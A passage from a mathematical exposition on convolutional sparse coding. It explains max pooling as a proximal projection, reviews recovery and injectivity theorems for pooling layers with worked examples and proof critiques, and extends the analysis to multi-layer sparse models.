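½ Σ vᵢ² − ½ max(vⱼ − β, 0)².

The largest response wins again, and the cost lowers it by β. If it is no larger than β, the pool stays empty. The exact minimiser is therefore

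z = unpool(maxpool(ReLU(Dᵀx − β))).

ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so max pooling before ReLU gives the same result as max pooling after it. If a pool spans several filters with different biases, max pooling selects the largest response after adding the biases.

The minimisation is part of proximal gradient descent, the general method behind ISTA and IHT. After each gradient step, it finds the point that best trades closeness to the result against a penalty or constraint. The full sparse coding problem here is to

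minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + β Σ zⱼ, subject to z ≥ 0 and at most one non-zero per pool.

A proximal gradient step from z = 0 first takes a gradient step of size one, which gives Dᵀx, and then solves the minimisation above. Convolution, bias, ReLU, pooling and unpooling with switches together carry out this proximal step. Without the pooling constraint, the same derivation gives the soft thresholding pursuit that Papyan and colleagues identified with convolution and ReLU.

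Expanding the two squared errors shows how good the step is:

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖x‖² − zᵀDᵀx + ½‖Dz‖²

½‖z − Dᵀx‖² = ½‖Dᵀx‖² − zᵀDᵀx + ½‖z‖².

Their first terms do not depend on z, so the only difference that matters is between ‖Dz‖² and ‖z‖². If D preserved the length of every code that obeys the pooling rule, a single step would solve the full problem exactly, even if D were not orthogonal.

### Pooling in the length-6 example

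In the small dictionary, filter a adds neighbouring samples and filter b subtracts them. The table shows the responses to x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ and what remains after ReLU and pooling, with no threshold.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of a | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| One pool for all six positions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pools of two | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
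| Response of b | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| One pool for all six positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pools of two | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With one pool per filter, the layer returns the exact code. Thresholding alone found the right support but returned 1.4 and 0.4, because it needed a threshold above 1.5 to remove the inactive atoms. Here pooling removes them, so the threshold can be zero and the active values are not reduced.

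Pools of two leave three spurious entries, a₃, a₆ and b₂, each from a pool that contains no true atom. A threshold of 1.6 removes all three and again leaves 1.4 and 0.4, so for this signal small pools don't improve on the threshold alone.

Max pooling over pairs of neighbouring shifts helps with the constant signal, where thresholding failed because all six shifts of filter a respond equally. Each pool keeps only the larger response in its pair. If ties go to the first position, the layer keeps a₁, a₃ and a₅ with a coefficient of √2 each, which is an exact code. This result is fragile because a slight disturbance could make the layer select a₁, a₄ and a₅ instead. A single pool for the whole filter would keep only one of the three atoms needed and lose two thirds of the signal's energy.

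Pooling can also discard a true atom. For x = a₁ + 2b₃, a₁ responds with 1, but a₂ overlaps both active atoms and responds with 1.5. With one pool per filter, the layer returns 1.5a₂ + 2b₃, which differs from x by 59% of the length of x, and no threshold can restore a₁. More passes may not help. IHT with half gradient steps, the size that suits this dictionary, converges to about 0.67a₂ + 1.67b₃, with an error of 37%. The true code has no error and obeys the pooling rule, but the set of allowed codes is not convex, so the algorithm can stop at a code that is only locally optimal.

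Pooling also fails to recover the support of 3a₁ + b₄, the signal in which a large coefficient hides a small one. In the pool of filter b, the interference at b₂ is 1.5, which is larger than the true response of 1 at b₄.

### One pool per filter

Gilbert and colleagues analyse the largest pools that stay within a feature map. Each filter has a single pool covering all its positions, so a code may use each filter only once. They also limit the total number of non-zeros to k. (In the stripe guarantees, k counted only the non-zeros in the densest stripe.)

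The recovery algorithm comes from a wider theory of structured sparsity. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) describes the structure by a list of permitted supports. It replaces the thresholding in IHT with a projection, M, onto the codes that have one of these supports, which gives model-based IHT. This is useful only if M can be computed quickly, as *Approximation Algorithms for Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2014) stresses. For some structures it cannot, and *Discrete Optimization Methods for Group Model Selection in Compressed Sensing* (2019) notes that finding the nearest permitted code can be NP-hard. Disjoint pools are about the easiest case, because one pass through the responses finds every maximum.

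Gilbert and colleagues describe one iteration as exactly one layer of a feedforward network, which is slightly too strong for two reasons. First, the iteration ends by rebuilding the signal and computing a new residual, which an ordinary layer does not do. Second, the projection keeps the largest response of each filter and then only the k largest of those, whereas pooling alone can leave as many non-zeros as there are filters. An ordinary layer uses its bias to remove the weak ones, so the number left varies from image to image.

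Makhzani and Frey (2014) found the same surplus in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. They trained networks to reproduce their input through a linear decoder from a code that kept only the largest response in each feature map. This constraint produced useful filters instead of ones that merely copied single pixels, but it also forced every atom to contribute to every image. They therefore added a second rule that kept only the strongest few per cent of each filter's maxima across a batch of images. After training, they switched both rules off and used ReLU with ordinary max pooling over small regions, because less sparse codes gave better classification.

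### How much the structure narrows the search

Limiting each filter to one position excludes many supports, but the saving is small if few filters are active. In a synthetic test by Gilbert and colleagues, 96 filters have 28 possible positions each and the code has ten non-zeros. The number of supports with at most one position per filter is

28¹⁰ × (96 choose 10),

whose natural logarithm is about 63.4. Without the rule, the ten non-zeros could be any of the 2,688 coefficients, and the logarithm is about 63.8. Ten coefficients chosen at random already belong to ten different filters 63% of the time, so the rule excludes only 37% of the supports.

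The logarithm is the relevant quantity because it determines how many measurements a random dictionary needs. In a theorem that Baraniuk and colleagues take from earlier work by Blumensath and Davies, the requirement is proportional to

ln(2S) + k ln(12/δ) + t,

where S is the number of permitted supports, δ is the permitted distortion and t sets the probability of failure. For wavelet coefficients that form a connected tree, Baraniuk and colleagues show that the structure lowers the requirement from order k log(N/k) to order k. A change from 63.8 to 63.4 makes almost no difference.

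The rule excludes more supports when the pools are nearly full. If all 96 filters are active, the logarithm of the number of possible supports is about 320 with the rule and 411 without it. A nerve cell's electrical spikes are a more extreme case, because the cell cannot fire again for a short time after each one. El Halabi and Cevher simulated signals of 200 samples with spikes at least 25 samples apart. For eight spikes, this spacing leaves 10.5 million of the 5.5 × 10¹³ possible supports. Adding the spacing constraint to basis pursuit lowered the recovery error across the numbers of measurements they tried.

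In the setting of Gilbert and colleagues, the structure barely reduces the number of candidate supports, so its main benefit is that each pool can carry out the projection on its own.

### Model-RIP and random filters

A single step is exact if the dictionary preserves the length of every allowed code. The model-based restricted isometry property, or model-RIP, is the approximate version of this condition. A dictionary has it with constant δₖ if

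(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most one non-zero per pool and k in total. The ordinary restricted isometry property demands the same of all codes with k non-zeros, including those that use several neighbouring shifts of one filter.

The theory needs a second constant, δ₂ₖ, for sums of two allowed codes, because the difference between the true code and its estimate has that form. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different allowed codes cannot produce the same signal, because their difference c would satisfy Dc = 0, which the lower bound rules out.

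This second constant still depends on many of the atom pairs that the pooling rule seemed to exclude. Any two atoms dᵢ and dⱼ, even neighbouring shifts of one filter, can appear together in a sum of two allowed codes. The code with a 1 at both positions has squared length 2, while the signal it produces has squared length 2 + 2dᵢᵀdⱼ. So δ₂ₖ is at least the mutual coherence μ. For the constant filter of length 11, whose neighbouring shifts have an inner product of 0.91, δ₂ₖ is at least 0.91.

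Gilbert and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that random filters have the model-RIP. Suppose that the input has c channels of N numbers, that each of m filters spans n numbers in every channel and has p positions, and that the filter weights are independent Gaussian numbers divided by √(cn). If

cn²/N ≥ (C/δ²)(k log(mp) + log(1/ε)),

where C is a positive constant, then the dictionary has the model-RIP with constant δ with probability at least 1 − ε. Longer filters and more channels help, and longer inputs make the condition harder to meet. If other things stay equal, the filter length has to grow like √(N/c).

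Apart from its effect on the number of supports, the one-per-filter rule provides the independence used in the proof. If a code uses each filter only once, the atoms it combines have independent random weights, so the entries of Dz are also independent and their squares add up to a value close to ‖z‖² with high probability. If a filter appeared at two overlapping positions, the same random weights would enter several entries, and the argument would no longer apply as it stands.

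That happens in sums of two allowed codes, which the reconstruction theorem requires. Gilbert and colleagues treat this case in a corollary, saying only that the constants change. It also happens with the small pools of practical networks, where one filter can be active in many pools at once. The proof has another gap, because it combines the failure probabilities of the different supports but not those of the infinitely many codes on each support. In the theorem that Baraniuk and colleagues quote, the term k ln(12/δ) accounts for these codes. It is about 44 for k = 10 and δ = 0.15.

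The filters in the synthetic test have length 5 in each of 32 channels, and each channel holds 32 numbers. This makes the left side of the theorem's condition 25 and the right side at least 79C/δ². Gilbert and colleagues do not give a value for C, so the theorem cannot be used to check whether these filters qualify. For randomly drawn codes, the measured ratio ‖Dz‖/‖z‖ stayed close to 1. This supports the model-RIP for typical codes, but the property must also hold for the worst code.

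### The reconstruction bound

Theorem 3.3 concerns a signal x = Dz with an allowed code z. The layer estimates the code as ẑ = M(Dᵀx), with no bias, and rebuilds the signal as x̂ = Dẑ. Then

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ (5δ₂ₖ/(1 − δₖ)) · √((1 + δ₂ₖ)/(1 − δ₂ₖ)).

The proof resembles the one for thresholding, with sums of squares in place of single responses. Since the projection chose the best support, the responses at its wrongly chosen positions have at least as much energy as those at the true positions it missed. The responses at the wrong positions are pure interference, and their combined size is at most δ₂ₖ‖z‖. The missed positions respond with at least (1 − δₖ) times the size of their coefficients, minus interference of at most δ₂ₖ‖z‖. Comparing the two shows that the missed coefficients have a combined size of at most

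(2δ₂ₖ/(1 − δₖ))‖z‖.

Adding the errors in the coefficients that the projection did find raises the factor from 2 to 5. The square root in the theorem comes from converting errors in the code into errors in the signal.

If both constants equal δ, the bound on the relative error is:

| δ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 1.03 |

Returning a blank signal always gives a relative error of exactly 1, and the theorem's error bound is no better than that once δ exceeds about 0.15. Even if δₖ were zero, the limit for δ₂ₖ would be about 0.17. Because δ₂ₖ is at least μ, the theorem is uninformative for any dictionary with a coherence above about 0.17. This includes the length-6 example and, by Gilbert and colleagues' measurements, the trained filters of the image classifier VGGNet.

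The theorem also assumes that the projection enforces the limit k. A layer that only pools may keep one entry for each of its m filters, and its guarantee then requires the constants for k = m. In the synthetic test, this raises the main term of the condition on random filters from 79 to 758.

Some error remains after one pass even without noise. Baraniuk and colleagues obtain a stronger result for CoSaMP, a related algorithm that, unlike a single layer, repeats the selection and solves a least-squares problem each time. If the model-RIP constant for sums of four allowed codes is at most 0.1, their bound on the error halves with every pass, down to a level set by the noise.

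### Whether the bound depends on the switches

Gilbert and colleagues say that their bound holds for any type of upsampling switches, meaning wherever unpooling puts the pooled values within their pools, but their proof does not support this. In Appendix B, they define ẑ as the responses restricted to the best support, which keeps each value where the maximum occurred. Their comparison between wrongly chosen and missed positions depends on keeping the values there.

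A code with moved values still has one non-zero per pool, but it is generally no longer the nearest such code. In the length-6 example, moving the coefficient 2 from b₄ to b₃ changes the rebuilt signal from 3a₁ + 2b₄ to 3a₁ + 2b₃. The squared length is 12 for the error and 13 for the signal, so the relative error is √(12/13) ≈ 0.96.

This example illustrates the problem but does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover this dictionary. Since a₁ − b₁ = a₂ + b₂, two allowed codes produce the same signal if coefficients may be negative, so δ₂ₖ is at least 1.

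A simpler dictionary does contradict the claim. With a single filter of length one and weight 1, D is the identity matrix and each atom is one sample. D preserves the length of every code, so both constants and the bound are zero. If the signal is 1 at the third position and 0 elsewhere, pooling returns 1. Unpooling this value to the first position instead of the third gives a relative error of √2. The bound therefore holds with the recorded switches but not with arbitrary ones.

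Gilbert and colleagues report relative errors of mostly 0.1 to 0.2 in their synthetic test, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they put each pooled value at a fixed place in its pool. A random filter is nearly orthogonal to its shifted copies, so moving most of the atoms should give an error near √2. Correctly placed values would produce errors of about 0.1. How much of an image the pooled values can restore without the switches is a separate, empirical question.

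### Where the correspondence breaks down

The projection proof requires disjoint pools. PyTorch's pools are disjoint by default, but a network may use overlapping ones, such as pools of three positions that start at every second position. Taking the maximum of each pool separately can then break the one-per-pool rule. Suppose three neighbouring responses are 3, 2 and 1, and one pool covers the first two while another covers the last two. The maxima are 3 and 2, which both belong to the first pool.

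Even if the maxima obey the rule, they may not give the nearest code. For responses of 2.5, 3 and 2.5, both pools select the middle position. The nearest allowed code keeps the two outer responses and drops the largest one, because 2.5² + 2.5² is 12.5 and 3² is only 9. *Structured Sparsity* (Kyrillidis, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2015) describes how to find the exact projection for overlapping windows on a line. This projection maximises the total energy of the kept responses, subject to at most one per window, and can be found by linear programming. Max pooling does not solve this problem because it takes the maximum of each window independently. When two pools share a maximum, the same position also appears twice in the list of switches used for unpooling, and according to the PyTorch documentation, repeated positions can make the result vary between runs.

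Max pooling also fails when a pool contains two true atoms. For the signal 3a₁ + 2a₂, thresholding finds both atoms, but a pool that covers all positions of filter a keeps only a₁. With pools of two, a₂ disappears if positions 1 and 2 share a pool, but both atoms survive if the pools start at position 2, so that position 6 shares a pool with position 1. Larger pools therefore suppress interference better but are more likely to remove part of the signal.

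Average pooling does not select a support, because it replaces the responses in a pool with their mean. A pool holding 3 and 1.5, for example, outputs 2.25. Copying the mean back to every position in the pool is also a projection, but onto codes in which neighbouring shifts within a pool have equal coefficients. Max pooling keeps only one coefficient per pool.

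## What pooled values keep and what the switch positions carry

Max pooling selects a support, but an ordinary classification network passes on only the values of the selected coefficients and discards the switches. In the length-6 example with one pool per filter, the signal 3a₁ + 2b₄ produces the outputs 3 and 2. All six circular shifts of the signal produce the same outputs, so later layers receive the same input for each shift. The values alone can be enough to recover the input if there are more pools or if something is known about which inputs to expect.

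### Inputs that share their switches

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, asked when pooled values determine the input. They studied K disjoint pools of L filters each, where every pool returns its largest absolute response. The switch pattern records which filter produced that response in each pool. Scaling an input does not change its switch pattern, so the inputs with a given pattern form a cone. Within one cone, each pool returns |fᵀx| for a single fixed filter f, so max pooling is a linear map followed by absolute values. Each cone has a different linear map.

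A two-dimensional example shows what the switches add. Let the first pool contain the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both pools return 1 for the input (1, 0.5), but they also return 1 for three other inputs, not counting changes of sign:

| Input | Winner in pool 1 | Winner in pool 2 | Value of a third pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | first filter | first filter | 1.1 |
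| (1, −0.33) | first filter | second filter | 1 |
| (−0.5, 1) | second filter | second filter | 0.5 |
| (0.33, 1) | second filter | first filter | 0.87 |

The switches separate all four inputs. A third pool with the filters (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), whose values are in the last column, also separates them. Extra pools can therefore make up for missing switches. Neither method recovers the overall sign, because x and −x have the same absolute responses.

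### The lower Lipschitz bound

Even if different inputs always have different pooled values, the values may be so close that a little noise confuses them. A lower Lipschitz bound limits this. It is a constant A > 0 such that

‖P(x) − P(x′)‖ ≥ A · min(‖x − x′‖, ‖x + x′‖)

for all inputs x and x′, where P(x) is the list of pooled values. Two inputs whose pooled values differ by η are then at most η/A apart, up to sign.

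Bruna and colleagues derive such a bound by comparing two switch patterns at a time. Its square is a sum of two terms. The first comes from the pools in which both inputs have the same switch, so that one filter f measures both. If the two responses have the same sign, the pooled values differ by |fᵀ(x − x′)|. If the signs are opposite, they differ by |fᵀ(x + x′)|. For a set Ω of these filters, let λ(Ω) be the length of the weakest response that the set gives to any input of length one. The term is then

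min over Ω of λ(Ω)² + λ(Ωᶜ)²,

where Ω and Ωᶜ run through every split of these filters into two groups. It is positive only if, in every split, at least one group spans the whole input space.

The second term covers the pools with different switches, where different filters measure the two inputs. The pooled values can agree there only if both cones contain inputs with the same list of responses, up to signs. The term therefore grows with the smallest angle between the two sets of response lists. It also includes a factor of 1/(4L), partly because the largest of L responses may hold as little as 1/L of the pool's energy.

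Larger pools lower the factor 1/(4L) in this bound, but each pool has more filters, which raises the total response. The cones also become narrower, so two inputs are less likely to share their switches. Bruna and colleagues conclude that pools can grow without making the layer ambiguous, although they think their bound is probably not tight.

### How many pools are enough

Bruna and colleagues show that if all filters have independent Gaussian entries and the input has N dimensions, max pooling is injective up to sign with probability one when K ≥ 4N. This means that two different inputs can share an output only if one is the negative of the other. The result holds for any pool size, though pool size affects stability.

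Their proof has a gap, because one step requires two random N-dimensional subspaces to meet only at zero in a space that may have just N + 1 dimensions, which is impossible for N above 1. But the result is correct, and counting equations shows that 2N pools are already enough.

Suppose x and x′ have the same pooled values. Each pool then gives one linear equation in x and x′. If its switches for x and x′ select the same filter f, the equation is fᵀ(x − x′) = 0 or fᵀ(x + x′) = 0. If they differ, the equation relates x and x′ through two independent random filters. N equations of the form fᵀ(x − x′) = 0 imply x = x′, and N of the form fᵀ(x + x′) = 0 imply x = −x′. If there are fewer than N of each, 2N pools give 2N independent equations for the 2N unknown entries of x and x′, so x = x′ = 0. There are finitely many switch and sign patterns, so with probability one the argument holds for all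 of them at once.

Trained networks often have fewer pools than this. The first layer of the image classifier AlexNet applies 64 filters at every fourth pixel, and pooling then halves the resolution again. Each block of 8 × 8 pixels with three colours is therefore reduced from 192 numbers to 64 pooled values, so no choice of filters can make the layer injective on all images. ResNet-34, a later classifier, produces 64 pooled values for every 48 input numbers, or 1.33 per number, which is still fewer than the two that the counting argument requires. Its filters are also neither random nor independent, since each one repeats at many positions.

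### Why sparse codes need a different argument

ReLU removes the sign ambiguity but adds another condition. A ReLU layer without pooling is injective exactly when, for every possible input, the active filters span the whole space. Freeman and Haider (2025) restate this earlier result in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* and prove that the best lower Lipschitz constant lies between half of λ_min and λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest λ of any set of filters that an input activates.

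Bruna and colleagues claimed the full value λ_min, which is too high. For a single number x with the two filters 1 and −1, the inputs 1 and −1 give the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs are 2 apart and the outputs are √2 apart, so the constant is at most 0.71, but λ_min is 1. They wrongly treated a difference after ReLU as at least as large as the difference before it, when ReLU can only preserve or shrink a difference. Their bound for max pooling with ReLU relies on the same result, so its constant is also in doubt.

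The condition on active filters conflicts with thresholding. If every bias is negative, as the sparse coding account requires, zero and all inputs close enough to it activate no filters, so the layer is not injective on the whole space. The recovery theorems for sparse codes avoid this problem by restricting the inputs to signals built from a few atoms. These theorems require few active filters, whereas the general theory requires at least N.

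### Recovery from values alone

Bruna and colleagues' experiments show how much restricting the set of inputs helps. They used MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 100 dimensions, and 16 × 16 pixel photographic patches, which have 256 dimensions. Each pool held two filters. Their algorithm starts from a guess, rescales the guess's filter responses in each pool to match the measured value, finds the signal that best fits the rescaled responses, and repeats. To get the first guess, they looked up the ten training images with the most similar pooled values.

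With 130 pools, this method recovered the digits exactly. For the photograph patches, with 330 pools, the average squared cosine between the recovered and the true patch was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A standard recovery algorithm that used no training images scored 0.48 on the digits and 0.39 on the patches. Both tests used about 1.3 pools per dimension, fewer than the general theorems require, so the results depend on information about digits and photographs from the training images.

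These figures are for pools that return the square root of the summed squares of their responses, a case for which recovery algorithms are well developed. Bruna and colleagues found max pooling about equally hard to invert. When recovery started from random guesses, applying ReLU before pooling made it easier. They caution that a different algorithm might change these comparisons.

### Decoders that receive the switches

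A decoder that has the switches, like the deconvolutional networks of 2011, does not need to infer positions. In *Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders*, Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) trained an ordinary convolutional network together with such a decoder. The pooled values, which they call "what", go to the next layer, and the switches, which they call "where", go to the matching stage of the decoder.

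One experiment tested the value of the switches on MNIST with pools from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16. The first decoder used the switches to unpool, and the second copied each pooled value to every position in its pool. The first decoder's digits looked clearer and cleaner. When digits were shifted by three pixels in a second experiment, the pooled values changed little, while the switch positions moved roughly in proportion to the shift.

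A network can reconstruct images well even when its pooled values carry little information. *A Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoder with Pooling* (2017) describes a network with switches that rebuilt MNIST digits almost perfectly, but its internal code was the worst of the networks compared for grouping the digits into classes. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, a decoder can draw a digit by putting a 1 at each recorded position, whatever the pooled values are. A version without switches also reconstructed the digits, so a trained decoder can do without switches on such simple images.

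Gilbert and colleagues tested the switches alone on photographs, using VGGNet. They replaced the pooled values with random numbers and passed these and the true switches to a pretrained what-where decoder. The decoded images were very noisy, but rough object shapes remained visible. On a relative error scale where a blank image would score 1, the image decoded from the fourth pooling layer scored 0.44, not far from the 0.38 they got with values estimated by one step of iterative hard thresholding. For the first three layers, the error was between 0.61 and 0.86.

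The number of switches makes this result less surprising. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, VGGNet's first pooling layer has 112 × 112 × 64 switches with four possible positions each, which can hold up to 1.6 million bits. The image itself takes 1.2 million bits at eight bits per colour value. The switches are far from independent, so they carry less information than this maximum, but the decoder for the fourth layer receives the switches of all four pooling layers. It has also learned from many photographs what images look like. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that no mathematical model has yet captured the information in the switches.

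*CompressNet* (2020), which uses similar networks to compress images, found that sending the switches to the decoder added too much data for extreme compression to be feasible.

### Max pooling as the strength of a wave

Another account of max pooling has no need for the switches. Many first-layer filters in trained networks resemble Gabor filters, which are short stretches of a wave that fade out at the edges. The response to such a filter also oscillates as the filter moves across the image. Near a position p, the response at p + h is roughly

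A(p) cos(ωh − φ(p)),

where ω is the filter's frequency, A the strength of the matching pattern, and φ its phase, which says where in its cycle the wave is. If the pool is wide enough to include a peak of the cosine, the largest response is about A(p).

The strength A is also the modulus, or absolute value, of the response to a complex filter that combines the Gabor filter with a copy a quarter of a cycle out of phase. A changes slowly from one position to the next even when the Gabor filter's response changes quickly. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, use this to explain why max pooling can make a layer stable when the image shifts slightly.

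In the continuous case, the approximation needs a pool whose half-width r satisfies

π/ω ≤ r ≪ 2π/ε,

where ε is the range of frequencies in the filter. The pool must span at least one wavelength, but it must be much smaller than the distance over which A changes.

In a real network, the pool contains only a few sampled positions, and all of them may miss the peak. AlexNet takes responses four pixels apart and pools them in groups of 3 × 3. For a filter with a wavelength of four pixels along one axis and no variation along the other, all nine samples fall at the same point of the cycle, so the maximum equals any single response and can be as low as −A. Leterme and colleagues derive a formula for the root-mean-square error, assuming that every phase is equally likely. The formula gives an error of 1.22A for this filter. For a wavelength of six pixels, the samples fall at three evenly spaced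 points of the cycle and the error is 0.23A. In the best case, with nine evenly spaced points, it is 0.03A. The error is small for most frequencies, and the frequencies with large errors form a regular pattern.

The theorem on the modulus is rigorous, but its bound is weak at the bandwidths of real networks. It limits the relative change after a shift to κ/2 per pixel, where κ is the filter's bandwidth. At the largest κ the theory allows for pooling, the limit is 39% per pixel for AlexNet and 79% for ResNet-34. The theorems that extend the result to max pooling also depend on a conjecture that Leterme and colleagues do not prove.

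Their measurements support the account for some filters. They classed 26 of AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters and 22 of ResNet-34's 64 as Gabor-like. On average, only 67% of these filters' energy in AlexNet and 76% in ResNet-34 lay within the permitted frequency range. To test the predictions, they replaced the trained filters with wavelets that cover all frequencies evenly and applied them to 50,000 greyscale photographs. Max pooling differed most from the modulus at the predicted frequencies. When they shifted the images by one pixel, max pooling was mostly unstable at the same frequencies, while the modulus stayed nearly constant everywhere. Filters that vary little in the direction of the shift were stable in any case.

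### When pooling helps and when it harms

In *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) describe the current evidence as mixed, since max pooling makes some layers more stable to shifts and others more sensitive. The length-6 example shows both effects. With pools of two and no threshold, the responses of filter a to 3a₁ + 2b₄ give the pooled values (3, 1, 1.5). Shifting the signal by one position changes them to (3, 1.5, 0), which is neither the same list nor a shifted copy. Shifting it by two gives (1.5, 3, 1), the original values moved by one pool.

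The large value survives the one-position shift because a₁ moves to a₂, which is in the same pool. The small values are interference, and the new grouping changes them. A threshold of 1.6 removes them, leaving pooled values of (1.4, 0, 0) both before and after the shift. A strong, isolated response is therefore stable as long as it stays inside its pool. When it crosses into the next pool, its entire value moves there at once.

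Full networks show the same periodic pattern. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of VGG-based models peaks when the image shift is a multiple of the pooling stride and dips in between. Some of this pattern remained after the researchers averaged each final feature map over all positions. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes a common remedy, proposed by Zhang, that takes the maximum around every position, smooths the result, and only then discards some positions. This makes the output much more stable to shifts.

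King and colleagues generalise max pooling from shifts to other transformations, such as rotations, and prove limits on how far a pooled value can change. For a shift of length ‖b‖, their general theorem reduces to

change in one pooled value ≤ ‖b‖ · ‖∇ψ‖ · ‖f‖,

where f is the image and ‖∇ψ‖ measures how steeply the filter ψ varies. The version they state for ordinary max pooling also grows with the width of the pool, but this comes from a cruder estimate of the filter's size and not from pooling. The maximum of a list can't change by more than the entry that changes most, so pooling never makes this limit worse. King and colleagues make a similar point about combined shifts and rotations, where they get the same limit with and without pooling.

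This limit applies to one pooled value at a fixed position and does not imply that the whole feature map moves with the image. Without pooling or stride, shifting the image by one pixel moves every response by exactly one position. After pooling, the responses move together by whole positions only when the image shifts by a multiple of the stride. Max pooling can therefore make individual values steadier but also make it harder for later layers to recognise a shifted pattern as the same one.

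### Support and phase

Max pooling can be described both as selecting a support and as estimating the strength of a wave, and the two descriptions are compatible. If the responses in a pool follow A cos(ωh − φ), the largest value is about A, and its position is about φ/ω, plus or minus a whole number of wavelengths. The pooled value is then the strength of the wave, and the switch records its phase. Unpooling with the switch places the filter so that its peaks line up with those of the image, as the sparse coding account also requires.

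Their ideal conditions differ, however. A Gabor filter moved by half a wavelength is almost the negative of the original, so a dictionary that contains both has a mutual coherence near 1, which is much too high for the recovery theorems to apply. The wave account also requires A to stay nearly constant across a pool, so the matching pattern must extend well beyond the pool. Such a pattern produces strong responses in several neighbouring pools, so the layer's code has several non-zeros where the sparsest code might need only one.

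## Stacking layers: the multi-layer convolutional sparse model

The recovery guarantees for a single layer assume that its input signal is a combination of a few atoms. The second layer of a network receives feature maps as input, so for it to perform a thresholding pursuit as well, those maps must be combinations of a few atoms from a second dictionary. Papyan and colleagues built this requirement into a signal model called multi-layer convolutional sparse coding (ML-CSC).

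### A code that is also a signal

ML-CSC with L layers assumes that

x = D₁z₁, z₁ = D₂z₂, …, z_{L−1} = D_L z_L,

where every code is locally sparse, meaning that the densest stripe of zᵢ has at most λᵢ non-zeros. The deep coding problem is to find all the codes, given the signal and the dictionaries.

The code z₁ is both the sparse code of x and the signal built from D₂. It has one channel for each first-layer filter, and each second-layer filter spans all of these channels, as in an ordinary convolutional network.

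Substituting each equation into the one before gives x = D₁D₂…D_L z_L. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, show that the product of the dictionaries is also a convolutional dictionary. With filters of length n₁ and n₂, the columns of D₁D₂ have length n₁ + n₂ − 1, the stretch of input that a second-layer response depends on. Papyan and colleagues call these columns molecules because each combines several atoms of D₁. A single layer of molecules can therefore build every signal that the stacked model can, and stacking only excludes signals whose intermediate codes are not sparse.

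We can add a second layer to the length-6 example. Its only filter, c, has weight 3/√13 for filter a at one position and 2/√13 for filter b three positions later. The code of x = 3a₁ + 2b₄ is then z₁ = √13 c₁, so z₂ has a single non-zero entry, √13 ≈ 3.61.

### Layered thresholding

The simplest approach to the deep coding problem is to threshold once per layer and treat each estimate as the next layer's signal. With two layers and the non-negative soft threshold, this computes

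ẑ₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀx − β₁) − β₂),

which is exactly the forward pass of a two-layer network without pooling.

In the example, the first layer with β₁ = 1.6 returns 1.4 for a₁ and 0.4 for b₄. The response of c₁ is then (3 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.4)/√13 ≈ 1.39, and the other five shifts of c respond with zero. Any β₂ below 1.39 gives the right support, but shrinkage in the first layer has already removed more than 60% of the second-layer coefficient. The two estimates are also inconsistent. The first-layer values have a ratio of 3.5, while any multiple of c₁ has a ratio of 1.5, so ẑ₁ does not equal D₂ẑ₂.

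### Uniqueness

Let kᵢ be the number of non-zeros in the densest stripe of zᵢ, and μᵢ the mutual coherence of Dᵢ. Theorem 4 of Papyan and colleagues states that if

kᵢ < ½(1 + 1/μᵢ)

in every layer, and the limits λᵢ also lie below these values, then the deep coding problem has only one solution. The proof applies the single-layer theorem repeatedly. The signal x has only one sufficiently sparse code z₁, so z₁ is fixed. It then serves as a known signal for D₂, which fixes z₂, and so on.

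Papyan and colleagues conclude that a network's activations are unique representations of its input, but this is true only of the codes that the network estimates. The activations differ from those codes even without noise.

The layers also constrain one another. In the example, the shifts of c do not overlap, so μ₂ is zero and the second layer alone does not limit the number of non-zeros in the deeper code. But the first layer allows only one non-zero per stripe, and activating any second shift of c would put two in some stripe of z₁, so the deeper code can have only one non-zero.

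### How errors grow with depth

Theorem 10 covers the noisy forward pass with the two-sided soft threshold. The same argument applies to a one-sided ReLU only if every code in the chain is non-negative, which depends on the later filters as well as the deepest code.

Let εᵢ₋₁ bound the error in any patch that layer i receives, where ε₀ is the noise in the signal. Let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest non-zero magnitudes in zᵢ, and let pᵢ be the number of non-zeros in its densest patch, meaning the region that one filter of the next layer covers. The condition on each layer has the same form as for a single layer. It can be rearranged as

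z_min > (2kᵢ − 1)μᵢ z_max + 2εᵢ₋₁.

If it holds in every layer, suitable thresholds βᵢ give the correct support throughout, and the error passed on is at most

εᵢ = √pᵢ · (εᵢ₋₁ + μᵢ(kᵢ − 1)z_max + βᵢ).

The bracketed term is the single-layer bound on the error in one coefficient, with the inherited error in place of the noise. The factor √pᵢ converts an error per coefficient into an error per patch.

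The inherited error enters the bound twice, once directly and once through the threshold βᵢ, which must exceed it. The bound therefore grows by a factor of at least 2√pᵢ per layer. With four non-zeros per patch, that is at least 4 per layer and 1,024 over five layers. The bound for hard thresholding has no βᵢ term, so its factor can be as low as √pᵢ per layer, or 32 over five layers in the same example.

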